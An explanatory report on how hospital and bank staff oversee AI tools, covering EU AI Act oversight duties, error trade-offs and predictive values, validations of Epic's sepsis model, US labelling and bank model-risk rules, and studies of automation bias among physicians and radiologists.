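# Human oversight of AI in clinics and banks: what staff need to understand

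## AI tools in clinics and banks, and what human oversight means

Human oversight of AI means the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Hospitals and banks use software that estimates how ill a patient is or how likely a borrower is to repay, and they usually rely on staff to catch its errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, starts its definition of human oversight from "the active involvement of at least one human operator". Most of the difficulty is in keeping that involvement active, because a nurse or loan officer can approve every output without checking it.

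### The systems and the people around them

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely something bad is to happen to someone. An emergency department might use one to rank waiting patients by how urgently they need a doctor. An image reader analyzes pictures and might, for example, outline a suspicious patch on a mammogram (a breast X-ray).

A credit model is a risk score for lending. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a typical one, which turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a number that a lender uses in deciding on a consumer loan or a mortgage.

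A language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It could summarize medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits, a task among the Commission's examples. A chatbot uses the same technology to talk directly with patients or customers, normally with no employee reading the replies before they go out. A bank's chatbot might explain the terms on a credit application form or tell applicants how a particular answer could affect their chances.

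Each of these tools has a provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, which is the hospital, bank or other organisation that uses it. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the EU's AI law, an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider, so a bank that builds its own credit model holds both roles. A deployer does not need to control the technology. *Label Me This* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, quotes Commission guidance on transparency under which the deployer is whoever is responsible for the decision to use a system and for how people use it. A clinic that rents a chatbot it cannot alter would therefore still be the deployer.

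| System | Provider | Deployer | Member of staff | Person affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage score | Medical software company | Hospital | Triage nurse | Patient in the waiting room |
| Mammogram reader | Imaging software company | Screening clinic | Radiologist | Woman who came for screening |
| Credit model | The bank itself, or a scoring company | Bank | Loan officer | Loan applicant |
| Report summariser | Software company | Benefits office | Case handler | Claimant |
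| Form-help chatbot | Software company | Bank | Agent who takes over the conversation | Customer |

Credit scoring does not always fit this layout. In one of the Commission's examples, a credit agency runs the model and passes the scores to a lender. The Commission treats the agency as the deployer, even though the lender makes the decision. On a plain reading, the loan officer then works for neither the provider nor the deployer, and the agency bears any deployer's duty to appoint a competent overseer, although its staff may never see the application.

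### One loan and one scan under three arrangements

Suppose a woman applies for an €8,000 loan to replace a boiler, and the bank's credit model gives her a low score. What happens next depends on where in the process the bank has put its staff.

With a human in the loop, a person must act on each output before it takes effect. At a bank, for example, a loan officer receives an application with a score and a recommendation to refuse it. The officer reads the bank statements and either confirms the refusal or approves the loan, and the bank tells the applicant nothing until the officer has decided. A clinic can handle mammograms the same way. The software outlines a patch of tissue, a radiologist examines the image and the outline, and the clinic sends no letter until the radiologist has signed a report.

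With a human on the loop, a system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. At the bank, the software now sends the refusal, and the officer sees the day's decisions on a screen and can withdraw one or halt them all. She may well notice that refusals have doubled since noon, but she probably won't notice this applicant. In the clinic, the software would file clear-looking mammograms as normal, while a radiologist would check a sample of them and could switch the filing off.

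Under full automation, nobody monitors the system's results. In a bank, the system sends a refusal when an applicant's score falls below the cut-off, and staff hear of the case only if the applicant complains. In a clinic, the system sends a patient an all-clear letter about a mammogram that no radiologist has seen.

Real workflows mix human review with full automation. A bank might let the model approve loans by itself and send only the proposed refusals to an officer. Approvals are then fully automated, so no one reviews a bad loan before it is approved. A screening clinic has the same gap if its radiologists look only at the scans that the software flags, because they never see the scans where it missed a cancer. Staff therefore need to ask whether a human is in the loop for each kind of output, rather than for the system as a whole.

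Another weakness of many on-the-loop designs is that they rely on the system to flag unusual cases. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025) lists this reliance among the myths identified by the European Data Protection Supervisor, on the ground that most systems cannot accurately assess their own limits. If a clinic changes its scanner and the new images differ slightly from the old ones, the software may keep producing scores without any sign of a problem. The radiologist on the loop would have to know about the change and understand that it could affect the scores.

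### Two kinds of error

A system that sorts people into two groups can make two kinds of error. It can miss something that is there (a false negative) or flag something that is not (a false positive). In a clinic, a false negative is a missed disease, and a false positive is a disease flagged in a patient who does not have it. In lending, the system flags borrowers it predicts will not repay, so a false negative means approving a bad loan and a false positive means refusing a good applicant.

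The two errors trade off against each other. Most such systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as an alarm. Suppose a bank scores 1,000 applicants and refuses everyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10%. It refuses 200 people, 160 of whom would have repaid, and 24 of the 800 who get a loan default. If the bank lowers the cut-off to 5%, it refuses another 150 people, avoiding 10 bad loans but turning away 140 more good customers. Lowering the cut-off on a clinic's image reader similarly means fewer missed cancers but more healthy women called back for tests. Moving the cut-off never reduces both errors at once; doing that takes a better model or a person who adds something the model lacks.

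Staff also learn about one kind of error far more readily than the other, and the kind differs between banks and clinics. A bank finds out about a bad loan when the payments stop, but it rarely finds out that an applicant it refused would have repaid. In a screening clinic, follow-up tests soon expose a false alarm, while a missed tumour may surface a year later in a different hospital. So a loan officer who goes by experience will tend to conclude that the model is too lenient, and a radiologist that the software raises too many false alarms. Either could be right, but their experience leaves out most errors of the other kind.

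A system can also fail in ways other than giving wrong answers. In the part of its draft guidelines on regulated products, the European Commission lists loss of function, late outputs and drift (performance that changes over time) alongside false negatives and false positives. Drift is hard to spot one case at a time, which is a reason to have someone on the loop even when someone else is already in the loop.

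### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes credit scoring of individuals because a score can determine whether someone gets a loan, a home or an electricity contract. According to the European Commission's draft, the high-risk class does not include tools that assess only companies, fraud detection tools or the form-help tool described above.

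Medical AI falls under a different rule, which makes a system high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product rules require an outside body to assess it before sale. This covers many medical devices, but not all. The risk of purely financial loss cannot make a credit model a safety component, because the European Commission does not count such loss as a danger to health, safety or property.

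Under the European Commission's reading, a system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, so a bank cannot make its credit model low-risk by having a loan officer review its output. Human involvement counts only as evidence that a tool does something narrow or preparatory. The medical-report summariser avoids the high-risk class on this basis, because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This exemption looks generous, since it depends on the case handler doing the reading that the summary is meant to save.

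For systems that are high-risk, paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what an overseer must be in a position to do. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an output without enough checking;
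- (c) interpret the output correctly, using the interpretation tools available;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The stop button makes most sense for someone on the loop. A radiologist who reads one image at a time has little to stop, so point (d) matters more for her. All five points concern what the overseer is able to do. Even if a provider builds a working override and explains the system's limits clearly, a loan officer may still click "confirm" two hundred times a day. Article 14 requires two people to verify a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, and it allows exceptions even there.

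The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". In practice, staff can easily have some of these without the others. A junior loan officer who needs a manager's signature for every override may have the training but lack the authority. A senior radiologist with full authority lacks support if each scan must be read in a minute. The Act's recitals, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* presents alongside the article, include an adequate level of AI literacy in competence. They also explain that the deployer has so much responsibility because it knows the context of use and the people affected better than the provider does.

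Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. For banks, complying with the governance rules in financial services law counts as meeting the general duty to monitor, but they must still appoint competent people.

*The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), cites an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt prepared for their obligations. It also argues that clinicians cannot effectively oversee or override a system without understanding its capabilities, its limitations and how it can go wrong.

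The Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, amended the EU AI Act to postpone its high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for Annex III uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

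A system already in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. A private bank that installs a credit model in 2026 and leaves the design alone could therefore run it for years without either article applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

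For medical devices, even the content of the rules could change. The amended Act in Osborne Clarke's copy lets the Commission limit Article 14 and some other articles, but not Article 26, where the product rules already give equal protection. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a separate proposal that would remove medical devices from the high-risk requirements altogether, although the Commission could later reapply the requirements to some of them.

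Complying with either article would not guarantee that the oversight works. EDPS (2026) states in a checklist that the effectiveness of human intervention depends heavily on how an organisation designs and carries it out. The law firm DLA Piper, commenting on that checklist, describes projects in which a governance document keeps a person "in the loop" but the actual workflow gives that person too little time and information. A radiologist with a minute per scan and a loan officer with two hundred files are both formally overseeing an AI system. What must they understand for their oversight to make anyone safer?

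## What staff need to know about a system's purpose and limits

A nurse or loan officer needs to know what a system is for before she can judge its output. A system's intended purpose is the task, users, population and conditions that the provider specifies for it. For example, a provider might specify that its mammogram software is for radiologists who screen women over 50 without symptoms, using images from certain scanners. If a doctor runs it on a 35-year-old who has found a lump, both the task and the population have changed, and the provider's test results may not apply to her. A hospital has reason to keep the provider's sales material, because under the EU's AI Act it counts towards the intended purpose along with the instructions and technical documentation.

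Systems also make mistakes when staff use them exactly as intended. To know how much weight an output deserves, an overseer needs answers to six questions:

1. What exactly does the output estimate?
2. Which information does the system use, and which does it lack?
3. On whom did anyone test it?
4. What happens to its performance when conditions change?
5. Which uses fall outside its intended purpose?
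6. How often is it wrong at the cut-off in use here?

She can know all of this without knowing how the system reaches its answers, which is a separate matter.

### The questions in a clinic and a bank

A score's name is often a poor guide to what it estimates. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, describe an algorithm that used patients' health spending as a stand-in for how much care they needed, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. Spending is a good guide to need only if equally ill people get equal amounts of care. In lending, a model might estimate the chance that a borrower will fall three months behind within the first year. A loan officer deciding on a ten-year loan could easily mistake that number for the chance that the borrower never repays, or for a sign of whether she can afford the loan.

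An overseer who knows a system's inputs can tell when she has information it lacks. A triage score might use a patient's age, pulse, temperature and blood pressure. If the patient's daughter mentions that he has been confused since the morning, the score won't reflect it, and the nurse has a good reason to move him up the queue. If the score already includes confusion, moving him up would count it twice. In a bank, a loan officer who knows about an applicant's new job has information that last year's payment records lack. But if he marks her down for a missed payment, he may be counting something the model has already counted.

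The people in the test data matter as much as the inputs. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives the example of a sepsis model trained mainly on intensive care cases. Such a model could learn to treat the hospital unit as a warning sign and underestimate the risk for a patient with clear symptoms on an ordinary ward. A lender that built its model on salaried employees has a similar problem with a self-employed plumber whose income is irregular. The model will still give him a score that looks as precise as anyone else's.

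Performance can also decline after a good start. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that in a model the US Veterans Health Administration used nationally, false positives increased over time and the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) fell. A credit model trained while interest rates were low may underestimate defaults once monthly payments rise. A bank can cause the same problem itself if it starts advertising on a comparison website, which may attract applicants whom other lenders have turned down. Their incomes might look no different from those of its old customers.

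Staff often start using a system outside its intended purpose because it is convenient. A ward that already has a sepsis score for every patient might use it to decide who gets the last intensive care bed, although nobody has tested whether the score ranks patients by how much they would benefit. A bank might have a model that predicts which customers will respond to a loan advertisement, and start using it to help decide who gets the loan. Under the AI Act, an organisation that puts a lower-risk system to a high-risk use, as the bank does here, takes on the duties of a provider.

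### Why an accuracy figure misleads

Staff may hear only that a system is "90% accurate". Two other figures describe its errors better. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system does not flag. Suppose a hospital uses a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on 1,000 patients in each of two departments, and that 10% of patients in the first department and 1% in the second have the condition.

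| | 10% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms (80% of them) | 80 | 8 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 2 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 990 |
| False alarms (10% of them) | 90 | 99 |
| Total alarms | 170 | 107 |
| Positive predictive value | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 8 ÷ 107 = 7.5% |
| Accuracy (all correct answers ÷ 1,000) | 89% | 89.9% |

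The software is identical in the two departments, yet an alarm is right almost half the time in one and about one time in 13 in the other. When a condition is rare, the healthy patients so outnumber the sick ones that even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the sick patients do. In general, if *p* is the share of patients who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

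Staff can do this faster at a bedside by using odds. With these figures, a sick patient is eight times as likely as a healthy one to set off an alarm (80% against 10%), so an alarm multiplies the odds of illness by eight. Odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, a probability of 47%, and odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99, or 7.5%.

Accuracy does not show any of this. It is slightly higher in the second department, where the alarms are much less reliable, because most of the correct answers there are for healthy patients who triggered no alarm. A broken machine that never raised an alarm would miss every sick patient, yet it would be 90% accurate in the first department and 99% in the second, higher than the real system in both.

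A nurse who knows only the accuracy figure may at first take each alarm as about 90% certain and start treatment that most of the flagged patients don't need. After a week of false alarms, she may decide the system is useless and ignore it, although an alarm in the second department still means that a patient's risk is more than seven times the average.

The same arithmetic applies to loans if the "condition" is a future default and the bank refuses everyone the model flags. If 10% of applicants for unsecured credit would default, the bank refuses 170 of every 1,000, including 90 who would have repaid. If it uses the same model on mortgage applicants, 1% of whom would default, it refuses 107 of every 1,000, including 99 who would have repaid. An officer reviewing refusals needs to know which group the applicants belong to.

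The example holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but in real hospitals they also vary with the patients. A hospital therefore can't rely on putting its own rate of disease into the formula. It has to measure how the system performs on its own patients.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score and updates it every 15 minutes. Epic developed and validated the model using data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

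Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It summarises performance over every possible cut-off, so a nurse can't work out from it how often an alert at her hospital's cut-off will be right.

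Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores from 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital system and found an AUC of 0.63. At the cut-off they examined, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis (67%). Only 843 of the alerts (12%) were for patients with sepsis, and clinicians had already given many of these patients antibiotics promptly. The other 183 had not received prompt antibiotics, so there were 38 alerts for each patient whose care an alert might have changed.

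Epic's figures differed from 0.63 largely because of a disagreement about what the model should estimate. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, explained that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore estimated which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong on its own terms, but a nurse who saw a "sepsis score" would reasonably have expected it to warn of cases that doctors had not yet spotted.

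The model also used antibiotic orders as inputs. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could therefore raise the score, and the alert would then seem to confirm her suspicion. She would need to know about that input to avoid treating the alert as a second opinion.

Other hospital systems got different results from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that AUCs in outside tests of the original model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The model performed as well as Epic had reported at some hospitals, while at others its scores were no better than chance. Staff could not have known how well it worked at their own hospital unless someone had tested it there.

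The COVID-19 pandemic then changed which patients hospitals were treating. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Patient numbers fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. The study did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct. They may have been, since hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response around bacterial infections.

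Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and each hospital can tune it on records of its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned it. The new version performed better than the original at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cut-off at each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

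| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Cut-off that catches 60% | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

A score of 20 is above the cut-off at Michigan and far below it at Emory, so a nurse moving between them would have to relearn what the number means. MetroHealth's alarms were right more often than Michigan's because it had so few false alarms, even though it had the least sepsis, which should make its alarms the least reliable. The researchers suggest that the model works better on sepsis that starts before a patient reaches hospital than on the more complicated cases that start on the ward. That would help explain why the two sites that treat only the most complex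 patients had the lowest AUCs.

Staff also need to know that Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the new version's scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count, so the model gave no reliable warning of them. At Emory, the figure was 10%. An emergency department nurse who took a low or missing score as reassurance during that hour would be making a mistake, and a higher AUC would not prevent it.

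These results may somewhat overstate the model's performance, because the alerts were live during the study and could have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that counted towards the definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The study was not designed to test whether the model saved lives.

Tuttle and colleagues avoided this problem at three hospitals near Boston, where the new version was running silently and without local tuning. Their results depended heavily on how they counted. They first counted by patient, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay for patients who never developed it. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every correct one. When they instead checked each hour of a stay to see whether sepsis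 followed a high score within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. Nurses receive alerts one at a time, so the second count is closer to what they would experience.

The error rates also depended on age. At the cut-off that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model wrongly flagged about a third of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis. Among patients under 34, it wrongly flagged almost no one but missed 65% of sepsis cases, though there were only 54 cases in that group. The right response when the model raises no alert therefore differs between younger and older patients.

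Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this. They found that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though it would not make the remaining ones more accurate. But when Tuttle and colleagues modelled the same mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They explain that an early false alarm can silence a later, correct one. Muting may still be worthwhile on an overloaded ward, but the staff there have to know that it is on. Otherwise, they may take eight hours without an alert as a sign that the patient is safe.

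### Labels and instructions

Staff can see very little of this information on a screen that shows a number from 0 to 100. Regulators and researchers have proposed several documents to provide it.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's intended purpose, the accuracy deployers can expect, known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the input data and the oversight measures under Article 14, and help deployers interpret the output. The Digital Omnibus postponed this duty along with other high-risk rules.

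Good instructions of this kind would answer most of the six questions. They can't include a hospital's own positive predictive value, because the provider doesn't know how common the disease is there or which cut-off the hospital will choose. They are also addressed to the deployer, so the hospital or bank still has to pass on the relevant parts to the person looking at the score.

In 2020, researchers at Duke University proposed a "model facts" label to inform clinicians directly. It lists a model's purpose, inputs, target population, test results and warnings on a single page, including situations in which clinicians should not use the model. A nurse could read little more than a page before a shift, but that length leaves little room to cover differences between wards or age groups.

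The United States made a longer version compulsory. Since January 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, has required certified health record software with a predictive tool to offer users 31 "source attributes". These include who developed and funded the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compared the list to a nutrition label.

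A label for clinicians should include information about funding. Nonalgorithmic shows why with a pilot scheme in which AI tools help to decide whether Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, will pay for a treatment. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The companies that supply the tools earn part of their fee from the savings on denials. That doesn't prove that the fee caused the wrong denials, but a reviewer who knew about it would have a reason to read denials closely.

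The requirement will end on 28 December 2026, when HTI-5, a rule ONC published on 28 October, takes effect. The rule removes all the source attributes and developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the medical device regulator and anti-discrimination rules.

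TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement. Other commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy and supervise software. This seems the better argument, because although a nurse on a night shift will not read 31 entries about a sepsis score, someone has to read them before the hospital chooses a cut-off and decides what to teach her. From the end of December, a hospital that wants the information will have to ask for it in its contract with the developer, which may be easier for large hospitals than for small ones. ONC may return to the oversight of AI in its next rule, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

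A label would not have been enough in the Epic case. The original model came with an information sheet that gave the developer's AUC. A clear statement of how Epic defined sepsis would have helped, and a good label could include that. It would also have helped to test the model on the hospital's own patients, which no label can replace.

### What US regulators expect of banks

American banks have no equivalent label for credit models, but they have guidance on managing those models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, in place since 2011, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), known as SR 26-2. The new guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

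The regulators link the sound use of a model to "a clear understanding of a model's limitations". They warn that even an accurate model can be high-risk if a bank misapplies it, and that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty. Before extending a model to a new use, such as moving from unsecured loans to mortgages in the example above, a bank should consider analysing that use and reviewing its controls.

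The regulators also encourage model users to question a model's assumptions, particularly when its results are unexpected. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is finished, sound practice includes telling the relevant people about its limitations and perhaps restricting its use. A loan officer working with such a model should therefore be told that it is unproven. The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. Few loan officers have that standing, so they need a way to raise doubts with someone who does.

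Many banks buy their models, and the vendor may keep the code, data or method secret. The regulators accept this but still expect the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking its accuracy. A bank can do some of this without the vendor's help. The Michigan researchers tested Epic's proprietary model by comparing its scores with what happened to patients, and a bank can compare a vendor's scores with what its borrowers repaid, though not for applicants it refused.

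The guidance is not enforceable. The regulators state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. The harms they list are mostly to the bank, such as financial losses and errors in financial statements. A model that wrongly refuses thousands of good applicants could seriously harm those people while costing the bank little.

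The guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The regulators call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit model, but not a chatbot that explains loan terms or a tool that drafts letters to customers. The bank has to work out suitable controls for those tools under its general risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use generative and agentic AI. On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

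## When to follow an AI's advice and when to override it

At the cut-off researchers examined at MetroHealth, one in five of the sepsis model's alarms was right. A nurse who knows this still has to decide whether to act on each alarm. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Nobody does this perfectly, and someone who always knew which advice was wrong would hardly need advice. The useful tests are whether people are more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice, and whether their judgment gives better results than following the system every time.

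### Two rates that measure reliance

Staff can rely on AI too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept its outputs too readily. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, distinguish two kinds of error that this bias causes. A doctor who treats a disease that the software wrongly reported makes an error of commission, and a doctor who overlooks a tumour because the software did not mark it makes an error of omission. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as when a bank clerk dismisses an accurate warning that a payslip is forged.

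The share of advice that staff accept does not reveal which of these problems they have. If a system is right 90% of the time and a doctor accepts 90% of its advice, she may have rejected exactly the wrong tenth, or a tenth at random. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what she thought before she saw the advice. They can then calculate two rates:

- adoption of correct advice = the times a person switched to the right answer ÷ the times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right;
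- resistance to wrong advice = the times a person kept the right answer ⁠÷ the times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

Ideally, the adoption and resistance rates would both be 100%. Someone who follows all advice scores 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, and someone who ignores all advice scores the reverse. Neither rate includes cases where the person and the system agree from the start.

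### The study of 46 physicians

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates with CORA, a system they built to answer questions about skin disease. CORA retrieves passages from guidelines and textbooks, and a language model uses them to write an answer that cites them. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physician chose an answer alone, saw CORA's answer with its citations, judged whether each cited passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed the original choice.

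Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts allow a fuller breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 (82.6%) |

The physicians adopted CORA's advice in 110 of the 171 cases (64.3%) where it would have corrected them, and kept their right answer in 31 of the 48 cases (64.6%) where CORA contradicted it. They were not following CORA blindly, but they made the wrong choice about a third of the time in both situations.

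If the physicians had followed CORA every time, they would have been right in 644 decisions (87.5%). With perfect reliance, they would have been right in 692 (94%). They knew enough to improve on CORA by 6.5 percentage points, but their actual accuracy was 4.9 points below CORA's.

Physicians' responses to CORA's advice depended heavily on whether they thought the citations supported it. When they thought at least one citation did, they adopted correct advice in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%), compared with 17 of 50 (34%) when they saw no support. But they resisted wrong advice in only 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) when they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 (92%) when they saw none. A cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and the physicians often missed this.

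The same counts are evidence against making doctors more suspicious of citations. In decisions where either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) when a citation seemed to support it. When no citation seemed to support it, CORA was still right in 50 of 75 cases (67%), but the physicians ended up right in only 40 of the 75. They resisted 92% of CORA's wrong advice in these cases by rejecting most of its advice, including two thirds of the advice that was right.

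These figures come from small groups. The 34.8% is based on only 23 decisions and has a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already doubted her own answer might have read a citation generously and then switched, in which case the citation did not cause the switch. The task was a simulation with exam-style questions, highlighted passages and no patient.

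Some of the improvement could also have come from thinking twice, because no physician took a second look without CORA. The table gives some evidence against this. In the 44 decisions where both the physician and CORA were wrong, no physician went on to find the right answer. But those questions were probably harder, and CORA's wrong answer may have discouraged further thought.

### Earlier studies, and why their rates differ

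*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported much worse results. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

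| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. It is unclear how many of these errors the suggestions caused. As Diagnostic Imaging reported, the researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists working without AI, and some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway.

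Experience gave fuller protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* than in the mammography study. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, down from 19 of 30 without the false mark. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable with or without it. Each group had so few readers that one or two people could account for much of the difference between the two studies.

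Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. To add time pressure, they gave the experts a 10-second countdown for half of the images in each round. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum share of tumour cells a laboratory needs for direct DNA sequencing.

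In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a wrong prediction. This is not the share of correct judgments that experts gave up, because the 560 also include estimates that were wrong to begin with and estimates where the AI was right. Only 29 estimates changed from wrong to right after the expert saw a correct prediction. So at the 25% line the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good, even though the estimates came closer to the true percentages on average. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

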